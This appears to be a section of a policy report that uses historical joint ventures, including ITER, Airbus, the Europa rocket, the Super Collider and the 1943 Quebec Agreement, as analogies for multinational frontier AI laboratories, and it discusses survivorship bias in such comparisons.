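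ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* (2025) describes the call for cooperation on fusion as one of the few items in the Geneva statement to have been fully realised. That overstates the project's success, because the reactor has never run. Still, the project has survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, the American withdrawal and the worst relations between Russia and the West since the Cold War, and it still includes both the United States and China.

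### What ITER can show about AI

Sastry and colleagues cite ITER among the projects in which geopolitical rivals worked together, and the 1985 Geneva summit suggests how the United States and China might begin. Their leaders could endorse cooperation in a sentence, leave the details to scientists and start with a cheap design study that either side could quit. This approach gave officials in Washington and Moscow political support for a project that had many opponents, and joint work began less than three years after the summit.

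But the reasons that fusion was easy to share mostly do not apply to frontier AI.

| | Magnetic fusion in 1985 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| First useful products | Expected in the mid-to-late 21st century | Already on sale |
| Military use | Indirect, after much adaptation | Direct, for example in cyberattacks and intelligence work |
| Research | Mostly published | Often secret |
| Main developers | Four public programmes of similar size | Mostly private companies in competition |

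In *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, Guerreschi takes ITER as a model for his planned laboratory, but says that AI, unlike fusion, should bring "massive exploitable capabilities" within a predictable time. He counts this as an advantage because the laboratory could raise money against its future income. This would make investors easier to find, but it would also give every member a reason to keep its best work to itself. Fusion's rewards were distant enough to largely remove that temptation.

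Officials in Washington saw a military danger in ITER, but the project went ahead because the danger they saw was in particular components, which they could keep under export controls while sharing the rest. The members of an AI project could not easily divide a general-purpose model in this way, so ITER is limited evidence that rivals could share one. The partners also produced only a design while the Soviet Union existed.

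Reagan repeatedly offered to share SDI with the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share its milking machines. If SDI had worked, it might have let the United States attack without fear of retaliation, so it was too dangerous for the Soviets to rely on a promise. Reagan and Gorbachev both supported a joint fusion reactor, but they could not agree on sharing SDI. ITER is therefore good evidence that rivals can share a technology whose value lies decades away, but almost no evidence that they can share one with decisive military value.

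ITER may be a better model for research on AI safety, which is how Ho and colleagues use it. They suggest that the major powers could share an interest in making advanced AI safe, even though monitoring each other's systems would be very difficult. For example, a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users might help both the United States and China without giving either a military advantage. Such work could begin with published research and small teams, as the fusion design did.

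Ho and colleagues also doubt whether it would be worth taking safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. ITER's members faced a similar problem, because the joint reactor competed with their national programmes for money. They therefore gave the national teams more of the work, which slowed the project. Fusion researchers could accept the delay because nobody expected a working power station soon. A joint AI project that took twenty-one years to reach a treaty, as ITER did, would probably be of little use.

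Reagan and Gorbachev took a different approach to the weapons that worried them most. Their Geneva statement called for deep cuts in nuclear arms and effective verification, and in 1987 they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. Neither side had to share a missile design. If American and Chinese leaders followed the whole Geneva statement, they would pair joint safety research with verified limits on the most dangerous AI systems.

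## Airbus and joint AI laboratories for middle powers

Airbus was founded to sell aircraft, whereas ITER's members share a machine that none of them will sell. In the 1960s American companies, above all Boeing, dominated the airliner market, and European makers were too small to compete alone. France and West Germany, later joined by Spain and Britain, combined their companies and paid to develop a new aircraft. They claimed no control over aviation, and Boeing remained free to build whatever it liked. Some writers on AI want middle powers to challenge American and Chinese companies in the same way.

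### How Airbus began

In September 1967, ministers from France, Britain and West Germany signed a memorandum to begin developing the A300, a twin-engine airliner for short and medium distances. France and Britain would each do 37.5% of the work and West Germany 25%, according to Airbus' *Trouble and strife 1968 1969*. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* reports that the three governments agreed to pay the full cost of development.

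Britain soon withdrew. Science Museum Group's *Airbus SE* dates this to December 1968, but *Perfidious Albion*, a historical study of the decision, dates it to 1969. The withdrawal damaged relations with France, where critics called Britain an untrustworthy partner. France and West Germany signed their own agreement on 29 May 1969, and their companies formed a consortium, Airbus Industrie, on 18 December 1970, according to IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute. Unlike a Baruch-style authority, Airbus could survive the loss of a founder responsible for more than a third of the work.

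Spain joined in 1971 and Britain returned in 1979. The aviation site Key.Aero gives the changing shares.

| Share of the consortium (%) | 1970 | 1971 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (Aérospatiale) | 50 | 47.9 | 37.9 |
| West Germany (Deutsche Airbus) | 50 | 47.9 | 37.9 |
| Spain (CASA) | – | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Britain (British Aerospace) | – | – | 20 |

Each Airbus country specialised in certain parts of the aircraft. Airways' *12/18/1970* gives the plan for the A300, with the cockpit and flight controls coming from France, most of the fuselage from West Germany, the wings from the British company Hawker Siddeley, the flaps from the Netherlands and the horizontal tail from Spain. ITER also divides its work among countries, but it is building one reactor. Airbus's partners made the same parts for hundreds of aircraft, so they could learn from their mistakes and spread the cost of coordination.

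The partners kept their own factories and sold parts to the consortium. As owners they wanted cheap aircraft, but as suppliers they gained from charging more. In 2001 they turned the consortium into a single company, owned mostly by EADS, a European aerospace group that later took the Airbus name. The group also makes military transport aircraft, helicopters and part of the Eurofighter. The founding companies had been making military aircraft all along, outside the consortium.

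### What Airbus cost and gained

Governments supported new Airbus aircraft with launch aid, a loan that Airbus repays from sales. Suppose a government lends $1 billion and receives $2.5 million for each of the first 500 aircraft sold. If all 500 sell, it gets back $1.25 billion. If only 200 sell, it gets back $500 million and loses the other $500 million.

The Americans called these loans subsidies. European governments replied that they expected full repayment, and that Boeing benefited from military contracts. The dispute reached the World Trade Organization in 2004, and its judges ruled against both sides. The United States and the European Union then imposed tariffs on each other's goods, which they agreed to suspend in 2021.

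Airbus took thirty-three years from its founding to catch up with Boeing. The A300 entered service in 1974, but Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing in a single year until 2003. Works in Progress considers Airbus's attention to customers the biggest reason for its success. American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* also blames Boeing, which cut research, outsourced heavily and returned money to its shareholders.

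Economists have found it hard to tell whether the public money was well spent, because reliable accounts are not available. In a simulation published in 1995, Seabright and Damien Neven estimated that Airbus would earn a comfortable return on the public investment, but mostly at the expense of Boeing's profits (Seabright 2005, *National and European Champions*). Consumers would gain only modestly. Competition would lower prices, but each maker would build fewer aircraft and lose some of the savings of large-scale production. Airbus also weakened McDonnell Douglas, the other large American maker. Seabright concluded that such public support might benefit Europe but was self-defeating for the world.

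Seabright also thought that few other industries suited the Airbus model. Designing an airliner costs a great deal, each aircraft becomes cheaper to build as output grows, and airlines have fairly simple needs, such as carrying a given number of people a given distance on as little fuel as possible. A company with patient backers can do well in such an industry. Seabright contrasted it with most kinds of software, where companies rise and fall more quickly. He knew of no rigorous evidence that politicians are worse than private companies at choosing projects, but he found politicians much slower to close projects that fail.

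### Two plans for a joint AI laboratory

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers combine their existing AI programmes in a Public AI Company. Public AI, a group that promotes AI as public infrastructure, presented the plan in September 2025 as a "third way" between American companies and the Chinese state (Public AI, *An Airbus for AI*, 2025). Two months later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio.

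| | Tan and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and others | "Bridge powers" with strong AI research but too little scale to compete alone; no fixed list |
| Funding | Public investment, computing capacity and advance orders; perhaps regulated returns, as for a utility | Money, computing capacity, data or staff from each member |
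| Product | Frontier models and a shared service for using them | General-purpose frontier models, with an emphasis on reliability |
| Openness | Starts with open models, but needs a business that can pay for new ones | Founders decide; the plan assumes licensing for illustration |
| Route to the frontier | Build demand with existing models, then train jointly | Pool resources and bet on methods that need less scale |

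Each country in the Public AI Company would choose a national organisation to take part. France might choose the company Mistral, and Spain its supercomputing centre in Barcelona. The organisations would train models together and sell them under a shared brand, then adapt them to their own languages and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare the organisations to airlines such as Iberia, which buy aircraft from Airbus and fly them under their own names.

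The company would start with a team of ten, which would have three months to build a first product from existing open models. The team would have about $150,000 worth of computing time, enough to run about 46 graphics processors around the clock over that period. The product could show that the laboratories work well together and that customers exist, but it would show little about whether the laboratories could train a frontier model.

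Tan and colleagues, whose brief Seabright commented on, address some of his worries. They would set milestones and plan in advance how to shut the company down if it missed them. They also reject permanent national quotas for contributions, so that politics would not determine who does the work. Governments that expected jobs and contracts at home in return for their money would find this hard to accept. Airbus and ITER both began with fixed workshares.

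Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They argue that no single middle power could sustain this spending in peacetime. They propose a joint project concentrated in a few core sites, with managers free from constant negotiation between governments and each member's rights to use the models based on its contribution.

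They also hope to bring researchers home. Of the hundred most-cited researchers in machine learning, they count 87 who work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who left long ago and now work for American companies, so it doesn't measure how many would move.

### The case against dependence

Abecassis and colleagues think a country without frontier AI has two bad options. If it buys foreign AI, the supplier can copy its data, raise prices or cut off the service. If it avoids foreign AI, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. National projects seem too small to solve this problem. Tan and colleagues note that ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for chatbots in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. Foreign companies can also buy a country's successful AI companies, as the American chipmaker AMD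 did with Finland's Silo.

The risk of a cut-off became more concrete in June 2026, when an American order briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites this as evidence that dependence could weaken a country's control over its hospitals, industry and defence. It proposes that middle powers concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, ports, hospitals and other places where buyers care who controls the system, rather than try to match the United States or China across the board. They would also adapt American or Chinese open models where they could do so safely.

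Brookings sees Airbus as an example of how to organise a joint AI venture. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft, its own money and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt to link data and cloud services, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings wants governments to commit part of their purchasing to the AI venture, because EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for Europe's AI gigafactories. However, the purchases would have to replace existing ones, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

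### What competing would cost

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, a plan for a frontier laboratory owned by middle powers, argues that a joint laboratory is worth building only if it reaches the frontier. If the United States gives its best AI only to itself and a few friends, a model some months behind will not protect anyone. If it keeps selling its best AI, importing would be cheaper than building. Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years.

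| Expense | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About three million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Using rented and government computers at the start | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht says his figures could be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. They are still a useful comparison with the blueprint's much smaller figures, which cover only a single training run or computing cluster. A laboratory must also pay for failed experiments, staff and replacement machines. The blueprint relies on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028. Together, the five would have about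 a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan.

The most likely early members in Leicht's plan are the EU, Canada and Australia. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to hesitate because they rely on American protection. The members' treasuries would carry the early risk and own the laboratory, an arrangement he calls an "Airbus model of strategic ownership". They could sell some of their shares later if the laboratory succeeded, but a member that left early would lose its investment.

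The project would also have to buy chips from Nvidia, an American company. Airbus similarly depended on American engines for its first A300s, but the engine makers wanted the sale and an airliner didn't threaten American security. Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocks the chips. Brookings warns against this threat because it could provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Brookings also cites a draft letter in which the United States tells partners in a supply-chain pact not to join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting aims, which could cover a middle-power project.

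Leicht doubts that governments will pay for his plan, and for now prefers deals that secure access to American AI. Brookings estimates that its narrower plan would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funding sources offer tens of billions.

His rejection of half measures goes too far, however. A hospital that loses access to the best model would be better off with one six months older than with none. A modest laboratory could provide that fallback, though it would do little for a government worried about an adversary's most advanced cyberattacks. The two plans therefore protect against different dangers, and a government could reasonably pay for the cheaper plan without expecting it to cover both.

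### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The Canadian AI company Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha are combining on a smaller scale. They announced an alliance in April 2026, which *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes as an attempt to avoid being left out of the AI race rather than to win it. They signed a merger agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

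In April, Cohere and Aleph Alpha valued their combined company at about $20 billion. Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* reports that Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €500 million and will supply computing capacity. In September the merger still needed regulatory approval, and ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reported that the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year.

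The two firms are not equal partners. Cohere had annual recurring revenue of $240 million in 2025, while Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts, for 2023, show less than €1 million. Aleph Alpha had also stopped developing frontier models. The deal looks more like a purchase than the founding of Airbus, where France and West Germany each took half.

The German and Canadian governments support the merger, and the companies promise to invest in both countries and to adopt safeguards for "digital sovereignty" (Cohere (2026)). But the merged company answers to its shareholders, and it plans to sell AI that governments and businesses can run on their own computers, a market that does not require the world's best model. Such a merger is much easier to arrange than a public laboratory. Leicht's $25 billion for acquisitions could pay for only one of Cohere and Mistral, which investors valued at more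 than €21 billion in September.

### Aircraft last for decades and AI models for months

Airbus had time to learn because an airliner can sell for decades, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix and conclude that a new company would have to be more like a research laboratory than a manufacturer.

Delay would also be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4 times a year. Airbus put its first aircraft into service about four years after the consortium was founded. At the assumed rate, the cost of a leading training run would rise from $480 million to about $16 billion over four years. A venture that raised enough money to match today's frontier and then moved at Airbus's pace would run out of money long before it caught up.

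Airbus and AI companies also have different kinds of customers. In the 1970s a few airlines, many of them state-owned, bought most aircraft, and governments could encourage them to order from Airbus. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people and many businesses, who can switch to a better model fairly easily. Brookings avoids some of this problem by focusing on public services and industrial systems, where contracts last longer and governments are large buyers.

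Latecomers to AI have one advantage that Airbus lacked, because anyone can download a capable open model and build on it, whereas nobody in 1965 could copy a Boeing 707. Abecassis and colleagues also point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders, and suggest that the next advances may depend more on new methods than on more chips. Leicht replies that the low training costs quoted for Chinese models leave out most of the research, and that if a better method exists, a laboratory with more chips will probably find it first. Nobody can settle this in advance, but a government that puts public money into the venture would be relying on a scientific discovery as well as good management, whereas Airbus's founders knew how to build aircraft.

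### Adding another competitor

Airbus's entry into the market mainly hurt Boeing, but another frontier AI laboratory could put people everywhere at greater risk if it led the others to spend less time on safety. Airbus's founders had no reason to slow Boeing down, and a joint laboratory on their model would have no power to slow OpenAI or its Chinese rivals. It would also create another set of model weights that could be stolen, and Leicht expects it to hire researchers who would bring American companies' methods with them.

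Abecassis and colleagues answer that the laboratory could start a "race-to-the-top". Many of the best researchers worry about safety, so a careful public project might attract them and force companies to become more careful to keep them. The laboratory would have no shareholders demanding quick profits, and it would give middle powers more influence over international rules. Tan and colleagues add that sharing control among several countries is safer than leaving it with one.

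These replies are strongest if the laboratory can be a little behind its rivals and still serve its purpose. But the blueprint says that only AI close to the frontier would free its members from dependence, and it counts stronger armed forces among the benefits. A laboratory with those aims would have to keep pace with its rivals, even when they cut corners. It might still help in negotiations, since its members would have something to offer in return for limits on everyone, but there would also be one more programme to restrain. Under Leicht's rule, members who leave early lose their money. He designed the rule to withstand American pressure, but it would also penalise a government that left because it thought the work had become unsafe.

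## Joint ventures that failed, and survivorship bias

Airbus was part of a larger effort by European governments in the 1960s to catch up with American aerospace companies. *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994) describes other parts of that effort, including the supersonic airliner Concorde and an organisation set up to build the Europa satellite launcher. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and its sponsors gave up in 1973. An estimate of how often joint ventures work has to count Europa as well as Airbus.

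Survivorship bias is the error of judging how often something succeeds from only the cases that survived and became known. Suppose governments have attempted 40 joint ventures in technology, of which ten succeeded and four of those became famous. A reader who knows only the famous four may conclude that joint ventures nearly always work, when only 25% of them did.

The same reader may also draw false lessons about design. Suppose that all four famous ventures began with an interim agreement, as Intelsat did, and the reader concludes that such agreements help. If 8 of the 10 successes and 24 of the 30 failures began this way, then 8 of the 32 ventures with an interim agreement succeeded, as did 2 of the 8 without one. Both success rates are 25%, so the interim agreement made no difference, but nobody could discover this without looking at the failures.

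In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) complains that scholars in her field have written a great deal about why NATO outlived the Cold War but have seldom compared it with alliances that dissolved once the threat had passed.

### The Europa rocket

Europa's first stage began as Blue Streak, a ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 miles that Britain started to develop in the mid-1950s. Its liquid fuel made it vulnerable to attack, and the cost rose sharply when the government decided to protect it in underground silos. In April 1960 the government cancelled it as a weapon and turned to American missiles.

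Britain then offered Blue Streak to its neighbours as the first stage of a satellite launcher. Krige and Russo give several reasons for the offer. It would salvage some of Britain's investment and keep British rocket engineers at work in case the country wanted another missile. It would also show that Britain could be a reliable partner in the Common Market, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan hoped to join.

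The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) began in 1964, the same year as Intelsat, with seven members. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Belgium provided a guidance station, the Netherlands the radio links for tracking the flight, and Australia a launch site. Each government managed its own part of the rocket and chose its own contractors, so ELDO's staff had little control over the engineering or the money.

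In December 1961 the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, one of CERN's founders, warned that it would be difficult to match three stages and a satellite from four countries, and that American progress would make ELDO's rocket obsolete before it was ready. ELDO's budget eventually grew to almost four times the original estimate.

ELDO launched an improved version of its rocket from French Guiana on 5 November 1971, after ten flights with limited results. According to one eyewitness, the stages had arrived separately, each with a national team that had written its own computer programs to monitor it. The rocket exploded two and a half minutes after take-off. Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang* reports that the investigators blamed the way the parts fitted together, not the parts.

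Countries can divide the work on a complex machine and still succeed. Airbus did, and so did the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which European governments founded in the same year as ELDO to do science in space. ESRO's members expected contracts in proportion to their payments, but by the mid-1960s French firms were getting about twice their share, while Spanish and Danish firms were getting less than half of theirs. Spain and Denmark both threatened to leave, but ESRO still put several research satellites into orbit.

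One difference was that ESRO's engineers coordinated the national teams that built the scientific instruments and supervised fitting them into each satellite. Nobody at ELDO had comparable authority over the whole rocket. A large rocket is also harder to build than a research satellite, so the comparison is not exact. But European governments seem to have concluded that the lack of central authority mattered. For Europa's successor, Ariane, France paid most of the cost and took overall charge, and other countries could choose whether to join.

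Krige and Russo warn against treating ELDO simply as a failure. French engineers gained experience on Europa that they later used on Ariane. ELDO also closed partly because Britain wanted a single European space agency, and partly because the United States decided not to build a "space tug" with Europe. The tug, a vehicle for moving between orbits, would have given ELDO new work. The French space agency, CNES, calls both versions of Europa failures in *Europa 2 (1971)* but credits them with laying the foundations for Ariane.

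Still, ELDO's failure left Europe dependent on American rockets for its larger satellites until 1979, so Intelsat's early success owed something to it.

### Euratom's reactors

A venture can also fail at its main task without closing. Six countries set up Euratom in 1958, largely to develop nuclear power together. Its research centre at Ispra in Italy worked on the ORGEL reactor. But the larger members had their own nuclear industries to support. France built reactors to a French design, and West German companies preferred American types. ORGEL never became the common European power reactor its supporters had hoped for.

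Euratom's reactor programme failed, but Euratom still exists and does other work, such as checking that nuclear material does not go missing. A list of closed organisations would therefore leave out that failure.

### The Super Collider's search for partners

The Superconducting Super Collider failed before it became a joint venture. It was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, and the United States began building it in Texas, mostly with its own money. In January 1991 the US Department of Energy estimated the cost at $8.25 billion and set a goal of raising $1.7 billion of that abroad.

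By September 1992 the department had obtained about $15 million, less than 1% of the goal, according to *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. Most of the $15 million was money saved by buying components from Russian and Chinese laboratories, where wages were lower than in American ones. The department counted the savings as foreign contributions. For example, it valued one Chinese component at $7.7 million, agreed to pay $3.2 million for it, and recorded the other $4.5 million as a contribution from China. GAO considered this method appropriate.

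The department's plan depended mainly on Japan. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), it hoped for $1,355 million from Japan, about 80% of the total. Japanese officials told GAO that they first wanted to see strong support from the President and Congress. They were also studying whether the project could become international instead of American. South Korea wanted a guaranteed chance to bid for a contract to make magnets, but the department refused. The western Europeans had committed most of their physics money to CERN, which was considering a large accelerator of its own.

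So Japan was waiting for Congress while members of Congress complained that no foreign money had arrived. In May 1991 two congressmen accused the department of pretending that it could easily raise the $1.7 billion, when foreign contributions were "virtually nonexistent" (Los Angeles Times (1991)). The only pledge then was $50 million from India.

GAO's *Federal Research* also estimated that the project's cost had risen from $5.3 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion, and reported that the department now expected only $400 million from abroad. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993. Texas had by then invested about $500 million, according to GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994). More foreign partners might not have saved the Super Collider, since its costs had doubled, but without them American taxpayers had to pay for nearly all of the increase.

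The Americans had also committed to Intelsat before consulting their allies, but in 1964 the Europeans had no satellite system of their own. In 1992 they already had CERN, and the United States was asking them to help pay for a machine whose site and design it had chosen. An American AI project that invited allies late might also struggle to persuade them to join if they had a good laboratory of their own.

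### How often international organisations end

Three failures show that joint ventures can go wrong, but not how often. Two studies of international organisations come closer to an answer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced what had happened to every organisation she could find that fitted her definition. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) covered a smaller group and also tried to measure whether those organisations were achieving anything.

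| | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Gray |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 561 of all kinds, with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets | 70 that try to promote free trade among their members |
| Period | Founded 1815–2005, followed until 2015 | 1948–2013 |
| Test | Dead if dissolved, expired, merged, replaced, or inactive for more than ten years | Whether it was active each year, and how much its members traded |
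| Result | 218 dead (39%) | About 52% alive, 38% "zombies" and 10% dead |

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39% somewhat overstates the rate of failure. Of her 218 dead organisations, 61 had successors that took over some or all of their work, and another 40 merged with other organisations or became part of them. She gives the example of ELDO and ESRO, which merged into the European Space Agency. Her figures therefore treat ESRO, which launched satellites, the same way as ELDO, which did not. If we leave out mergers and successions, 110 organisations dissolved, expired or faded away, about 20% of all those she studied.

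Survival, however, does not prove success. Gray counts an organisation as alive in a given year only if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicts from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. If the model predicts $100 billion of trade and the members trade $80 billion, Gray classes an organisation that still meets as a zombie for that year. Her percentages combine all the years she studied, so one organisation can appear in more than one category. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, went eighteen years without a full meeting before it revived in 2012.

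Because Gray included the weak organisations, she could compare them with the others. She found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real freedom to make decisions and if their offices were in cities where people wanted to live. ELDO's staff had very little authority, which fits the first finding, but ELDO was not in her sample because it did not promote trade.

Some of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results look encouraging for scientific ventures. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than most others. Of the 19 that existed in 1914, only two ended during the First World War or soon after it, whereas both security organisations did. Over the whole two centuries, security organisations also had a higher death rate when she did not count mergers and successions as deaths. A frontier AI venture would be hard to classify, since its technical work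 would affect its members' security.

She also found that organisations with more members survived better, though she cautions that successful organisations may simply attract more members. The finding still raises doubts about AI proposals that favour a small group of trusted allies. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations dissolve far less often than minor ones, with only 21 major ones dissolving since 1815. An AI venture with a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars would be major, but some organisations may have become major only because they lasted.

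None of these figures measures how often joint technology ventures succeed. Many of the long-lived technical organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, such as the Universal Postal Union, set common rules and do not have to build working technology. Her definition excludes companies such as Airbus, projects between only two governments such as Concorde, and projects that never found partners, such as the Super Collider. ITER's treaty came too late for her sample, but her definition would count ITER as alive even though its reactor has never run. Gray measures success by trade, which cannot show whether a laboratory has succeeded.

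### The ventures that governments never start

Even a complete list of failures would leave out the ventures that governments considered but rejected. Suppose that governments had considered 100 ventures, gone ahead with the 40 invented ones, and rejected the other 60 because the technology had too much military value to share. A researcher who tracked down all 40 would correctly find that 25% succeeded. But this would be the success rate for technologies that governments were willing to share, and she could not infer from it how the other 60 would have turned out.

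This second selection happens before a venture begins, so finding forgotten failures like Europa does not correct it. A researcher who studied only ventures that began would miss the Baruch Plan, for example.

The same selection affected the ventures that did begin. CERN's founders chose a field without reactors or bombs, the Pentagon built its own satellites outside Intelsat, and fusion power was decades away when Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed it. These circumstances made the ventures easier to start but also make them poorer guides to sharing a weapon.

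Europa is less of an exception than it looks. A rocket that can launch a satellite is closely related to a missile, but Britain offered Blue Streak to its partners only after deciding that it was no longer useful as a missile. Krige and Russo write that governments saw space as strategically important, with military and commercial uses as well as scientific ones. The larger countries therefore kept their own space programmes alongside the European one, whereas in high-energy physics they were willing to put the European programme first.

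The selection probably makes joint ventures look more successful than they would if governments had also tried to share their most important weapons. But a common enemy might make allies work harder at a military project than at a civilian one, and joint weapons projects are better evidence on that point than civilian laboratories. For frontier AI, the bias matters most if the technology turns out to have decisive military value. If it is mainly commercial, ventures like Airbus and Intelsat are roughly the right comparison.

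### What one success can prove

The best reply to the survivorship bias objection is that a single success proves something is possible. Intelsat is a counterexample to the claim that no group of countries could jointly own a valuable new technology, however many other ventures failed. Survivorship bias weakens only claims about how likely a venture is to succeed, or about why the successful ones worked.

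Hadshar and MacAskill mostly make the modest claim. In their report for Forethought, they describe Intelsat as "proof of concept" and do not say that most such ventures succeed, so the 30 failures in the invented example would not weaken the modest claim.

Hadshar and MacAskill also call Intelsat a "particularly feasible" model and, later, an "unusually feasible" one. These are judgements about likelihood, so they need some comparison with other models and with ventures that failed. Hadshar and MacAskill give reasons, such as Intelsat's voting rules, and these may be good, but a single successful case cannot show that the same features would produce the same result elsewhere.

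The same is true of their explanation for Intelsat's speed, which is partly that it had few founders. ELDO also began with a few allies, who went from a British tour of European capitals in early 1961 to a working organisation in 1964. The small size of the group may have helped them reach an agreement, but they did not produce a working rocket.

A government deciding whether to pay for an AI venture needs to know how likely the venture is to succeed. Suppose it would cost $100 billion and be worth $300 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If success were certain, the government would gain $200 billion. With a 25% chance of success, the venture would be worth $75 billion on average, so the government should expect to lose $25 billion. It would break even, on average, with a one in three chance. The government can't tell from Intelsat's success alone whether the chance is higher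 or lower than that.

Intelsat shows that countries can share a technology, but its members never had to share one that their armed forces badly wanted for themselves. It therefore cannot show whether the smaller membership that Hadshar and MacAskill suggest would be enough for frontier AI.

ITER is even weaker evidence, because writers on AI, including Sastry and Hausenloy and their colleagues, began to cite it before it had worked. It shows that rivals can keep building together through a war in Europe, but not yet that they can finish the reactor, let alone that a shared project would reach its goal before a competitor did.

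## Joint projects in weapons and weapons-related technology

Intelsat, CERN and ITER left military work to their members, but governments have sometimes tried to do it jointly. Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb in 1943. Western governments later planned a common European army and a jointly owned fleet of nuclear missiles, but formed neither. Since the 1970s Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have enriched uranium together through the company Urenco. Australia now plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its agreement with Britain and the United States.

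### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They wanted the bomb as soon as possible, and thought it wasteful to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic during a war. The United States therefore paid most of the cost of production.

The two leaders promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give other countries information about it without each other's consent. Britain therefore had a veto over American use of the bomb. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the President considered fair.

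A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Its members and their advisers would share all information about the project with each other. Scientists in the two countries would share results if they worked on the same part of the project. The two countries would share information about designing, building and operating large plants only under separate arrangements, which the committee would approve where they seemed necessary to finish the bomb quickly. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to information about large plants, which it would need most if it wanted to build its own.

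At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy, for military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation".

The two governments soon disagreed about what the promise meant. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its work at home during the war and was now entitled to the results. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included plans for a plutonium plant. American officials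 also worried about putting such plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

### Why the agreement did not bind Congress

Congress settled the dispute with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act. The Act barred any exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. It also made it a crime to pass on data about weapons or the production of bomb material in order to help a foreign nation. The penalty was up to twenty years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the offender meant to injure the United States.

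The Act made an exception for international arrangements, but defined them as treaties approved by the Senate or agreements that Congress approved "hereafter". Only arrangements made after the Act could override it. The Quebec Agreement did not qualify, because Roosevelt had never sent it to the Senate and Congress had never voted on it.

According to Hansard (1954), the record of British parliamentary debates, Churchill told Parliament that he could not reveal the agreement during the war, so "the question of ratification did not arise" in either country. Few people in London knew about it. Attlee recalled that the War Cabinet had learned that some agreement existed, but not what was in it, and Churchill did not disagree.

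In a 1954 debate, Churchill said that he had shown the text to Senator McMahon in Washington in January 1952, and that McMahon had answered, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954). This is Churchill's account of a private conversation, and he told it to blame Attlee for the loss of American help. But he also quoted a public statement in which McMahon said that his committee had not known of the agreements when it drafted the law. Attlee replied in the same debate that he had assumed the American government would inform its own legislators.

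Congress could have passed the Act even if it had known about the agreement, but its members would at least have known that they were breaking a promise to an ally.

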